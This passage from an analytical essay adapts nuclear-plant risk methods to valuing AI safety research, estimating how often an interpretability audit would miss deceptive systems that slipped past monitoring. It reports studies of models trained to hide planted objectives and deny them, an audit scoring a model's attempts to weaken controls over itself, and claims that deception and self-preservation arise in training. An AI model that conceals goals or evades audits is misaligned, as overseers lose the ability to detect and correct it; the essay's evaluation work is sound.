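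The NRC has long required a similar calculation for severe accident mitigation alternatives, which are possible changes to a plant's equipment, procedures or training that would prevent a severe accident or limit its harm. The NRC began to consider them when licensing reactors after a 1989 court decision about the Limerick plant. It also considers them when renewing a plant's licence, unless someone has already analysed them for that plant.

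The NRC's *National Environmental Policy Act Cost-Benefit Analysis Guidance* describes a procedure in which analysts first collect candidates, partly from lists of components and human actions ranked by FV, RAW or risk reduction worth. Since a safeguard the plant lacks can't appear on these lists, analysts also look at the most important accident sequences and at improvements other plants have considered. They may also consult a panel of experts on the design or take suggestions from the public.

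The analysts then work out a maximum benefit by assuming that a candidate would eliminate all severe accident risk. This is the dollar value of avoiding radiation exposure of the public and workers, damage to property outside the plant, and the plant's own losses. Any candidate that costs more than this is not worth building, however well it works. For the remaining candidates, the analysts count only the accident sequences that each one could affect, which gives the equivalent of B in dollars.

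The *Beaver Valley Power Station Units 1 & 2 License Renewal Application* uses this method. For Unit 1, the maximum benefit was $5,120,856 over 20 years (a later table gives $5,129,572), about two-thirds of it from avoiding property damage outside the plant. The plant's staff listed 189 possible improvements and dropped those that didn't suit the plant, were already in place, addressed only minor risks or clearly cost too much. For each of the rest, they changed the risk model to include the improvement, ran it again, and subtracted the new cost of accidents from the old one.

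They made these runs deliberately generous. To value a gas turbine generator, for example, they assumed that the plant would never suffer a station blackout, in which it loses all its alternating-current (AC) power. This lowered the frequency of core damage by 11%, a benefit worth $400,000, but the generator would cost more than $7 million. Since even a perfect generator would not pay for itself, they didn't need to estimate how often a real one would fail. The staff refined the model only if the generous benefit exceeded the cost. Five candidates remained potentially worth their cost, including fire barriers between ventilation fans and stronger walls around the emergency batteries.

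A funder of AI safety research could use ceilings in the same way, to reject weak proposals before estimating their failure probabilities. But a high ceiling is not enough to justify a project, because a safeguard that nearly always fails removes almost no risk.

Beaver Valley also shows that ceilings can't always be added together. The staff gave the same benefit, $13,900, to each of five proposals to improve the plant's direct-current power supply, from larger batteries to fuel cells, because they valued all five with a single run of the model in which that supply never failed. Carrying out all five would not have produced five times the benefit, because they would all have removed the same risk.

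The most risk a safeguard could remove also depends on the system around it. Making one set of backup batteries more resistant to earthquakes was worth $525,000 at Unit 1 but only $3,800 at Unit 2, because the diesel generator that the batteries serve could power an important cooling system at Unit 1 and very little at Unit 2. The value of an interpretability audit could differ as much between two AI developers if one already had an independent team with the power to stop a release.

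The most a safeguard could remove also depends on which outcome is measured. A filtered vent, which would release pressure from the containment building while trapping radioactive material, did nothing to prevent core damage at Unit 1, but in the generous run it reduced the radiation dose outside the plant by 27%. That reduction was worth $1.2 million, while the vent would have cost $9 million. The bowtie's 12.4% is like the frequency of core damage because it covers only whether people lose control of AI, not what happens afterwards. A plan for regaining control could therefore remove none of the 12.4%, however many lives it might save. To value such a plan, an analyst would need a usable model of the right side of the bowtie.

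### Ceilings that add up to more than the total risk

Combustion Engineering, a reactor manufacturer, carried out a similar review for a reactor that was still a design. Combustion Engineering's *Design Alternatives for the System 80+ Nuclear Power Plant* (1992) considers eleven features beyond those in the reactor's risk assessment. Its engineers assumed that each feature would work perfectly, along with everything it depended on, and calculated how much it would reduce the population's radiation dose. These are four of the eleven:

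| Feature | Reduction in dose | Most it would be worth paying | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment spray | 90% | $27,600 | $1,500,000 |
| Filtered vent | 85% | $26,300 | $10,000,000 |
| Batteries and emergency feedwater | 69% | $21,100 | $2,000,000 |
| Cooling for pump seals | 16.5% | $6,034 | $100,000 |

The remaining seven features range from 6.7% down to 0.002%. The eleven ceilings add up to about 277% of the total risk because several features would stop the same releases. Each ceiling is correct for a feature added on its own, but their sum does not measure how much risk the features would remove together.

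Suppose a second new barrier in the bowtie covered the same three paths as the audit, and each of the two failed independently half the time. Either one alone would remove 3.1 points. Together they would remove (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × 6.2, or 4.6 points, so the second would add only 1.5. A funder considering several projects should therefore put a placeholder for each into the model and calculate the total for each combination.

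None of the eleven features was worth its cost. The new design's core damage frequency was already about a hundred times lower than that of existing plants, so even a 90% reduction removed very little harm. A ceiling should therefore always appear in percentage points as well as a share of the total. The review left out property damage, which made up most of the maximum benefit at Beaver Valley. Including it would probably not have changed the conclusion, since even the most cost-effective feature cost about 17 times its calculated benefit.

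### A test with a safeguard that now exists

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the US nuclear industry developed a safety strategy called FLEX (Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies). Plants store portable pumps and generators on site to keep cooling their fuel during a long loss of power, and can bring in more equipment from elsewhere. *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues, 2025), a draft report for the NRC, added FLEX to a model of a nuclear plant as it was in 2012. The aim was to find how much less often the core would be damaged while the reactor was shut down, for example for refuelling.

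They added two events to the part of the model that covers station blackouts. One represents the failure of FLEX as a whole, and the other represents a fallback for when FLEX fails, in which operators keep a steam-driven pump running without any of the plant's installed electrical power. The fallback works only at stages of a shutdown when the steam generators can still carry heat away. Each event is in effect a placeholder, a single basic event with no detailed fault tree of equipment failures and human errors behind it. If FLEX and the fallback are both certain to fail, the blackout sequences give the same results as in the original 2012 model.

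Wood and colleagues then tried several failure probabilities, which they chose by expert judgement:

| Case | FLEX failure probability | Pump failure probability | Core damage per million years | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant in 2012 | 1 | 1 | 12.5 | – |
| Pessimistic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.9 | 36.9% |
| Main case | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 49.4% |
| Optimistic | 0.1 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 60.5% |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 66.0% |

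Portable equipment could remove at most 66% of core damage risk, however much it improved. That is close to the 68% of the risk that came from accidents that began with a loss of grid power, the kind FLEX was meant for.

These results also provide a check on the formula. The perfect and pessimistic cases together imply that, of the 66% reduction in the original risk, about 15.6 percentage points come from accidents where both actions could help and 50.4 from accidents where only FLEX could. With these figures, the formula predicts reductions of 49.5% for the main case and 60.5% for the optimistic one, almost exactly what the full model produced.

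By the same arithmetic, FLEX alone would reduce core damage by about 46% in the main case, and continued pump operation adds the last 3 percentage points. Without FLEX, a pump with the same failure probability would appear to reduce core damage by 11%. But the 2012 model gave continued pump operation no credit, because it was unlikely to succeed and would not have left the plant stable even if it had. Some of the pump's value therefore depends on having FLEX, much as an AI monitor may be of little use without a reliable way to shut the system down.

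### What happened to the rest of the model

Adding FLEX made some unrelated accidents look more important. For example, operators preparing a reactor for refuelling can drain too much water from it by mistake. FLEX barely changed the core damage frequency from this accident, which fell from 1.23 to 1.22 per million years, but the accident's share of the total rose from 10% to 19% because the total nearly halved. The same would happen in the bowtie. An audit with a failure probability of 0.5 would raise the misuse path's share from 20% to 26% without changing how likely misuse is to cause a loss of control. The larger share could be a good reason to work on misuse next.

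The size of the benefit again depended on which outcome was measured. In the main case, FLEX lowered the frequency of core damage by 49% and the risk of early deaths near the plant by 64%. Nearly all of the risk of early deaths came from a group of accidents, most of which began with a loss of power from the grid.

Wood and colleagues also had to correct for paths that their two new events did not cover. Some blackouts begin with another fault that then causes a loss of grid power, and the model handled these elsewhere. The team added a rule to give FLEX credit for the most important of these paths and accepted that a few smaller ones would not get it. In another part of the model, they removed an older allowance for running the pump by hand, since keeping it would have counted the same action twice. An analyst adding a barrier to the bowtie should check for both missed paths and double counting.

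Core damage frequency differs by less than a factor of two between the pessimistic and perfect cases, so they concluded that a more detailed estimate of FLEX's failure probability would add very little to their project, although some regulatory decisions might need one. That reasoning makes sense for judging the plant's safety, but not for deciding what research to fund. The audit's failure probability also can't change the bowtie's total by more than a factor of two. But the audit would remove 3.1 points if it failed half the time and only 0.6 if it failed nine times in ten, so the value of the research project that adds it differs fivefold.

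When Wood and colleagues modelled FLEX, the equipment and its written procedures already existed, so they also knew which accidents it applied to. For a safeguard that is still a research proposal, the list of paths it would apply to is partly a guess.

### What a proposal must specify

If someone proposes a barrier called "alignment is solved", the description doesn't limit which paths the barrier blocks, so the placeholder goes on all six. B then equals R, and the ceiling is 12.4 points, or 100% of the risk. This result is true by definition, because the barrier is assumed to block every path by which people could lose control of AI. The maximum benefit at Beaver Valley is the same kind of number, but the engineers there used it only to reject candidates and never counted it as the benefit of any candidate.

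The claim weakens when applied to particular paths. The bowtie's misuse path starts with an AI system that is already aligned, so solving alignment would leave that path's 2.5 points of risk in place and could remove at most 80% of the total. For the other paths, an analyst would need to know which systems the solution covers, who has to adopt it, and what happens if a developer applies it incorrectly.

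FLEX shows that a barrier can be a single number in the model and still have a precise definition. Wood and colleagues listed what had to happen for it to succeed, and a research proposal should be able to give the same kind of answers:

| What to specify | FLEX | Interpretability audit |
|---|---|---|
| Paths it can interrupt | Shutdown accidents in which the plant loses all AC power | Power-seeking, deceptive alignment, value lock-in |
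| When it acts | After grid power and the installed generators have failed | Before release, on systems that passed all earlier checks |
| What people must do | Declare a long power loss, reduce the load on the batteries, connect the portable equipment and keep it fuelled | Get full access to the system, find the hidden goal, and report it to someone with the authority to stop the release |
| What counts as success | Cooling continues and AC power returns within 72 hours | The developer withholds the system until a new audit finds the goal gone |

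Filling in such a table may lower the ceiling. For instance, "before release" leaves open whether the audit covers systems that a developer uses only internally. If it doesn't, the audit can't stop a system that escapes control during internal use. The analyst should then split each of the three paths into internal and public use, and apply the placeholder only to the public part. If a third of the risk on those paths came from internal use, the audit's ceiling would fall from 6.2 points to 4.1. The developer could restore it to 6.2 by also requiring an audit before internal use.

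## Estimating how often the new safeguard would fail

An interpretability audit could reduce the bowtie's total risk by at most 6.2 percentage points. The actual reduction depends on q, the probability that the audit fails on a system that has already got past every other barrier on the path.

The audit can miss a much larger share of the systems that get past monitoring than it would miss in a laboratory test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all deceptive systems hide their goals badly and half hide them well. Monitoring misses 10% of the bad hiders and 90% of the good ones, or 50% overall, which is the bowtie's figure for interpretability and monitoring. The audit misses 20% of the bad hiders and 80% of the good ones, so a laboratory that tested it on an even mixture would report a failure probability of 0.5. But nine in ten of the systems that get past monitoring are good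 hiders, so the audit would miss 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 74% of them. It would therefore remove about a quarter of the remaining risk instead of half.

On the deceptive alignment path, a system reaches the audit only if its deception has survived both corrigibility training and scalable alignment, which were meant to remove it. No laboratory has a collection of such systems on which to test an audit, so researchers use model organisms, which are AI models they deliberately train to have a known flaw.

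### Audits of planted flaws

Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game at Anthropic in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Interpretability helped them, but *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that searching the training data by meaning was a strong alternative, though an outside auditor might not have that data.

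One miss in four attempts is very little evidence. With few trials, engineers often estimate a failure probability as (failures + 0.5) / (trials + 1). The formula comes from the Jeffreys prior, a starting assumption chosen to favour no particular answer. Here it gives 1.5 / 5 = 0.3, with a 90% interval from about 0.05 to 0.65. Even this interval is too narrow, because all four teams examined the same model and the result is weak evidence about other flaws.

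Sheshadri and colleagues tested many more models by using an AI agent in place of human teams. They trained 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version, either weakly or strongly, not to admit the behaviour. The agent audited each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per audit, and the audit counted as a success if one was correct.

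| Audits | Share that missed the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only, all models | 64.5% |
| With the best tool, all models | 42.0% |
| Easiest quarter of models, average over tools | 48.7% |
| Hardest quarter of models, average over tools | 77.8% |

The best tool used a second AI model to write many openings for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format. It didn't examine the audited model's internal workings. White-box tools, which read or alter those workings, raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest quarter of models but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against admission.

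Some of these failures came from the way the agent used its tools. In one case, it used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, and several of those features related to competitive programming. The model's hidden behaviour was writing the expected test answers directly into code, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't find it. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that thinking of the right guess is harder than checking it.

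The miss rates could be too low or too high. The agent knew there was a behaviour to find and had ten guesses, which made the test easier than a real audit. But the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, outdated model, and a current model would probably find more.

More recent work on probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, gives much better results. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts to recognise when a model says something it internally represents as false. In one test, two models gave the same denial of the same hidden goal, but only one had the goal. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Another team had found probes ineffective in the same setting earlier in 2026.

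A 6% miss rate would make the audit an excellent barrier, but this rate comes from a test in which the question already included the right goal. An auditor of a new system has to think of that goal first, which the AuditBench agent struggled to do. The probes also detect only knowing falsehoods, so they aren't designed to catch misleading but true statements, or a harmful tendency that the system never has to lie about.

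Results also depend heavily on the kind of flaw. In *Pando* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent must predict a model's decisions, white-box tools added nothing to ordinary questioning when the model explained itself truthfully. Some helped when its explanations were missing or false, which is the case that matters for deception. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases planted in medical models. All three white-box methods helped it find racial bias, but one, which alters the model's internal activity, made age bias harder to find. A single success rate for "interpretability" would therefore leave out most of what an analyst needs to know.

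### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers know what they have planted in a model, so they can count how often an audit misses it. They can't do the same for a production model, because for hidden objectives and strategic deception, the only known truth is what researchers planted. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words.

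Audits of models in actual use have the same limitation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes an automated audit of Beam by its own developer. A frontier AI model acted as the auditor in 16 scenarios and simulated every tool and service for up to 60 turns. The scores measure how often Beam took an opportunity to weaken a control over itself. The developer cautions that they don't establish whether Beam would do this in deployment or could succeed against real controls. A low score could mean that Beam has no such tendency or that the audit failed to bring it out, so the score can't be used as a value for q.

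Natural flaws are likely to be harder to find than planted ones. Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training a finished model on a narrow topic. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this changes a small, readable part of the model's internal workings, while a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in small models, including false beliefs about baking cakes and a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method, then tried to detect it with four white-box tools. Quirks mixed into a model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise, were often among the hardest to detect. Quirks that one model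 had learned by imitating another were usually even harder.

These were very small models with harmless quirks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to frontier systems. Some natural flaws could also be easier to find than planted ones. AuditBench models are trained not to admit their behaviour, and a model with a natural flaw may not have had such training. A company might also learn of an ordinary bad habit from users' complaints, without any audit. But the deceptive alignment path is about systems that conceal their goals, and in that case the planted flaws are probably easier to find.

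### Could audits become reliable?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known optimist. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) reports that he wants the company to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027. The goal comes from his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which argues that people can't stop AI progress but can influence the order in which things are built. The case for interpretability is that overseers need evidence that doesn't depend on a system's answers, because a system that can deceive them can give whatever answers they want. The probe provided this kind of evidence when it distinguished two identical denials, and the quick change from ineffective probes to accurate ones suggests that the field can improve fast.

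Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied in 2025 that he used to hold a similar view but had changed his mind. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he writes that he doesn't expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways of checking the safety of superintelligent systems, by interpretability or any other method. He still considers interpretability worth investing in as one part of a larger set of defences. By December his team had acted on this view, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes its move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and toward methods it can test on today's systems. Nanda is optimistic about some of these methods and told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

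One commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* was sceptical that evidence from inside a model would convince other people that the model was deceptive. If it didn't, q would be higher, because an audit only helps if someone acts on it. Another thought that even near-perfect detection might turn out badly, because people would then hand parts of the oversight to AI systems that could fail in other ways.

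Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest. In a later edit, Nanda acknowledged that he had set out to refute a stronger claim than Amodei had explicitly made. Detecting most problems is also a much lower standard than high reliability. An audit with a q of 0.3 would meet only the lower standard, but it would still be valuable in the bowtie. Lowering q from 1 to 0.3 removes 4.3 points, while lowering it further to 0.03 removes only another 1.7. Nanda's argument doesn't show that q must be close to 1, but it is a strong reason not to use a q close to zero, particularly in a model that runs to 2070 and so probably includes systems far more capable than today's.

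### When one weakness defeats several barriers

The good hiders at the start of this section got past both checks because they were hard to detect by any method. Engineers have a simple way of calculating the effect of a shared cause like this, called the beta-factor model. If two identical components each fail with probability q, and a share β of those failures has a cause that disables both, then approximately:

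Probability that both fail = βq + (1 − β)²q²

With q at 0.01 and β at 0.1, this gives about 0.0011. If the two failures were independent, the probability would be 0.0001, so a fairly small shared cause makes both safeguards failing almost eleven times as likely.

An audit isn't identical to the barriers before it, but the same reasoning applies. Let β now be the chance that whatever got a system past the earlier barriers also defeats the audit, and let q₀ be the audit's failure probability when there is no such shared cause. Then:

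q = β + (1 − β)q₀

The audit removes a fraction (1 − β)(1 − q₀) of the risk on the path. If β is 0.5, the audit removes half as much risk as its laboratory result suggests, however good that result is.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how much alignment techniques overlap in this way. They begin with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if they are perfectly correlated, it happens once in ten. Dung and Mai then judged seven real techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, AI systems colluding with each other, or developers being unwilling to pay for safety. One of the seven conditions is that strong deceptive tendencies emerge early in training:

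| Technique | Conditions that could defeat it | Could early deception defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 5 | Yes |
| Training on AI feedback | 6 | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalization (a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model) | 6 | Yes |
| Debate (two AI systems argue before a human judge) | 5, and 1 unclear | No |
| Representation engineering (finding and altering concepts inside a model) | 2 | Yes |
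| Scientist AI | 1, and 2 unclear | No |
| Iterated amplification (people split hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems) | 2 | No |

The three cheapest techniques all fit how companies train models today, but they share five of the seven failure conditions, so using them together adds less protection than it appears to. Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable technique can deserve priority if it fails under different conditions from the rest. They suggest combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses.

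Representation engineering is the important row for an interpretability audit because it is the only interpretability method in the comparison. One of its few weaknesses is early deception, which could also defeat all three of the cheap training methods. This suggests a high β on the deceptive alignment path, where training and interpretability are the barriers.

The comparison is only a rough guide. Dung and Mai call it exploratory, and it contains no probabilities. They call a technique vulnerable if it has a non-negligible chance of failure, which could mean 5% or 95%. They leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, and representation engineering changes a model instead of auditing it. Their table is also inconsistent with their text in places. In the table, they list iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception, but in the text they write that the AI systems working on its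 subtasks may be prone to it.

AuditBench provides some direct evidence of overlap. The additional tools helped least on the hardest quarter of its models, where nine of the twelve did worse than ordinary conversation and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. But the overlap was far from complete. With one automated auditing tool, the agent found a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without it, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 without it. Using two methods that miss different flaws is therefore worth more than either result alone would suggest.

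In the bowtie, suppose first that the audit misses 30% of the dangerous systems on each of its three paths. It then removes 0.7 × 6.2 = 4.3 percentage points. Now suppose that flaws which beat the existing inspection also tend to beat the audit. The deceptive alignment and value lock-in paths both have an interpretability barrier already, so q might be 0.7 on those two and stay at 0.3 for power-seeking:

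0.7 × 0.0198 + 0.3 × (0.0270 + 0.0149) = 0.026

The audit now removes 2.6 points, about 40% less than before. Raising q from 0.3 to 0.7 corresponds to a β of 0.57, which means more than half of the systems that got past earlier barriers did so for a reason that also defeats the audit. Keeping q at 0.3 for power-seeking may be generous, since that path has its own barrier for red teaming and audits. If q were 0.7 there too, the audit would remove only 1.9 points.

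### What happened to a convenient number in nuclear safety

The nuclear industry has had a dispute about the failure probability of a new safeguard. After US plants bought portable pumps and generators under the FLEX programme, the industry wanted credit for them in its risk models. Its white paper proposed an initial failure probability of 0.1 for getting the equipment into place under normal conditions, and also used 0.1 as the basic chance of human error.

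In December 2015, NRC staff objected that the human error figure was "not supported by any analyses or data" (*NRR\DRA PRA Licensing Branch Comments on Industry White Papers for Crediting FLEX*). They accepted that a single cautious value might be good enough for some limited decisions, but not for changing the terms of a plant's licence.

The staff also objected to the industry's averaging over conditions. The white paper treated extreme temperatures and similar problems as unlikely to coincide with a need for FLEX. That may be true when the trouble starts inside the plant, but an earthquake or storm that creates the need for portable equipment can also make the equipment harder to move and connect. The failure probability on an ordinary day is then the wrong number to use, just as an audit's success rate on ordinary test models is. The staff added that the equipment estimates didn't seem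 to include common-cause failure.

The industry then collected data from 99 plants, mostly up to 2019. The NRC's *Regulatory Audit Summary* (2020) of a draft report questioned whether the test runs had put the equipment under a realistic load, since faults can go unnoticed when a generator is idling. The draft still had no analysis of common-cause failure. For equipment with few tests, it relied heavily on engineering judgement, a method that Atwood, Mack and Ma (2020) had reviewed for the NRC. The final report avoided that method by merging small categories of equipment into larger ones.

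The final results in *FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis* (Degonish, 2022) show that portable diesel generators failed to start in 67 of 1,549 attempts, a probability of 67.5 / 1,550, or 4.4%, by the Jeffreys formula. Once running, they failed nine times in about 937 hours, and the report estimates a rate of roughly 1% per hour. *FLEX Equipment Reliability Data* (Linthicum and Powell) describes the failure rates during running as higher than expected. *NRC’s audit results for the PWROG’s FLEX OpE data collection and analysis* (Montecalvo, 2020) reports that the draft had put the failure rates for FLEX generators at three times those of permanently installed ones for starting and five times for running.

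A rate of 1% per hour is serious for equipment that may have to run for days. Linthicum and Powell multiply the hourly rates by 24 and report figures from 0.25 for generators to 0.68 for air compressors. These are expected numbers of failures, and the corresponding chances of at least one failure are lower, about 0.22 and 0.49. A single generator has about a 25% chance of failing within a day, including failures to start. If a plant has a spare that fails independently, the chance that both fail is about 6%. The white paper had said that equipment reliability shouldn't be a serious concern and used 1% for equipment with a spare.

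The new figures also have weaknesses. Plants rarely run this equipment for more than an hour at a time, so a 24-hour figure is extrapolated from a few early failures. Linthicum and Powell hope the rates will fall as plants fix the causes.

The data also covered only the machines, so they couldn't confirm or refute the disputed 0.1 for human error. The NRC asked six experts, three from its own staff and three from industry, to estimate the probability of human error. Xing, Kichline and colleagues (2020), in *Applying HRA to FLEX*, report that the panel's estimates were higher than those for ordinary control-room actions, partly because the scenarios were deliberately difficult and some workers had no hands-on training. The estimates were so sensitive to each scenario's details that they apply only to the scenarios the panel considered.

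An AI audit could easily follow the same course. Researchers can measure how well a tool finds planted flaws, much as plants could count how often a generator started. It is far harder to test whether an auditor would get full access, recognise a natural flaw and persuade a company to stop a release, all under commercial pressure.

### Setting a range for q

An analyst should first write down, for each path, which barriers have already failed and what the audit would then have to do. Members of the NRC's panel similarly agreed on detailed scenarios, studied the same evidence, discussed it in five remote meetings and a workshop, and gave ranges along with the factors that would raise or lower them. A panel on AI audits could do the same for each path, and its members should know how the tests they rely on were biased.

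Test results can then provide a value for q₀. The auditing game suggests 0.3 if skilled human teams with good access are the right comparison. The hardest AuditBench models suggest almost 0.8. It is better to treat these as two ends of a range than to average them, because nobody knows which models most resemble the systems that would reach a real audit. AuditBench has thousands of audits, but they cover only 14 behaviours, and repeated audits of the same model shouldn't count as independent evidence.

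The last step is to add the overlap with earlier barriers. Zero is a reasonable lower value for β unless there is evidence that the audit catches what other barriers miss. For the upper value, the example below uses the 0.57 from the calculation above on the two paths that already have an interpretability barrier, which turns a q₀ of 0.78 into a q of about 0.9:

| Assumption | q for power-seeking | q for deceptive alignment and value lock-in | Risk removed (percentage points) |
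|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the auditing game, no overlap | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| Result of the auditing game, with overlap | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Hardest AuditBench models, with overlap | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The range from 0.8 to 4.3 points is wide, but each end has a stated reason, which a single figure such as 0.1 would not. To use 0.1 on all three paths, and so claim 5.6 points, an analyst would have to argue that probes will work as well on natural flaws as on planted ones and that auditors will think of the right goals to ask about. If the main doubt is whether the overlap exists, the analyst can treat the cases with and without it as rival risk models.

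A fairly cheap experiment could narrow the range. Researchers could take a large set of models with planted flaws, run a company's existing monitoring on all of them, and audit only the ones that monitoring missed. This would measure q and its overlap with monitoring together, without a separate estimate of β. If the audit missed 6 of 20 such models, the Jeffreys formula would give a q of 0.31, with a 90% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.5. The result would be more relevant to flaws that arise naturally if researchers mixed some of the planted flaws into the models' original training, as Szablewski and colleagues did.

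## Research that changes which paths to catastrophe exist

An interpretability audit adds a check on AI systems without changing them. Other research aims to replace today's systems with a different kind. A replacement could remove several threats at once, merge separate paths to catastrophe or split one path into two, and it would also have its own ways of failing.

An analyst can't enter such a change as one more barrier. A new barrier removes (1 − q)B from the total risk, which is never negative, so the formula can't show a design making anything worse. It also leaves every path without the barrier exactly as it was. To value a replacement, the analyst has to build two whole models, one for a world that runs on the old design and one for a world that runs on the new, and subtract:

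Reduction in risk = R(old design) − R(new design)

Each model needs its own search for hazards, because someone who starts from the old model and crosses out whatever the new design prevents will miss any failure that only the new design has.

### Removing a hazard from a chemical plant

Chemical engineers have dealt with this kind of change since the 1970s. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, objected that the industry kept adding protective equipment around large stocks of dangerous material when it could often do without the material. His 1978 slogan was "What you don't have, can't leak." Engineers now call the idea inherently safer design, which means keeping less of a dangerous substance, replacing it with a safer one, using it under milder conditions, or simplifying the plant.

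In 1984, methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant made the chemical as an intermediate step in producing the pesticide and stored it in tanks. Better equipment for neutralising escaped gas would have improved a barrier. Combining the same ingredients in a different order would have produced the pesticide without methyl isocyanate, which would have removed that path to catastrophe. But both methods need phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War, so a risk model of the alternative plant would still have included a path for a toxic leak.

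A replacement can also cause harm that the risk model doesn't cover. Early refrigerators used poisonous gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. From about 1930, manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons, which are nonflammable and not poisonous in ordinary use, so leaks became far less dangerous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. An analyst updating a fault tree for household poisonings would have been right to delete the path for refrigerator leaks, but would have missed the damage to the ozone layer because the tree covered only harm inside the house.

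### How Scientist AI would work

The best-developed proposal for a replacement in AI is Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes a system with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and a question-answering system uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. If asked whether a drug lowers blood pressure, the system would weigh the theories that fit the evidence and return a probability and some indication of how far to trust it.

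The system has two other proposed uses besides the guardrail, which would block an AI agent's next action if the estimated risk of harm was too high. Scientists could use the system to generate hypotheses and plan experiments, and it could help researchers work out how to build superintelligent systems more safely.

The case for expecting such a system to have no goals depends on where goals come from. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio hypothesizes that deception and self-preservation come from the two main stages of current training. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded behavior more likely, and staying in operation helps with almost any rewarded task. If he is right, several of the bowtie's threats share a cause, and a training method without that cause could remove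 them together.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out such a method in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It starts by relabelling the training data. A claim that the Earth is flat becomes "Someone wrote that the Earth is flat", which the system takes as a fact and has to explain. "The Earth is flat" is a separate statement whose truth the system estimates. This should let the system learn from human text without copying the writers' motives.

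Training then scores the predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of data. It never rewards a prediction for what happened after people acted on it, a property that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Developers who later observe those effects can add them to the data for a future training run as ordinary observations. Separate code, called a scaffold, sends questions to the predictor and controls which answers are released. The scaffold withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

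Other non-agentic designs would need different risk models. Earlier research on "oracles" mostly aimed to confine a finished superintelligence and let it only answer questions. Such an oracle might still have goals and pursue them through its answers, whereas Bengio and colleagues want training that never produces those goals. Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, would replace a single general agent with many narrow services. The main new hazard would then probably be how people connect them.

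### What exists so far

LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025, is developing Scientist AI. So far it has published far more theory than evidence. The safety case describes what the relabelling software must do but doesn't include a finished algorithm for it, and leaves the experiments that would test its assumptions to future work. LawZero lists one experimental study among its research, which tested ordinary language models rather than a Scientist AI and found that they can detect when someone interferes with their internal activity.

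In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an interview published by 80,000 Hours (2026), Bengio described two planned sets of experiments. One trains small models from scratch by the new method and compares them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other adjusts existing open models to behave more like a Scientist AI, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

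### Could goals arise inside a predictor?

Training searches through an enormous number of possible predictors, and it might settle on one that fits the data well and also has a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues answer with an upper limit on the probability. They sort predictors into groups by how well they fit the training objective. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. Let R_shell be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and let C_bad be the most that training could multiply that share. Then:

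Probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

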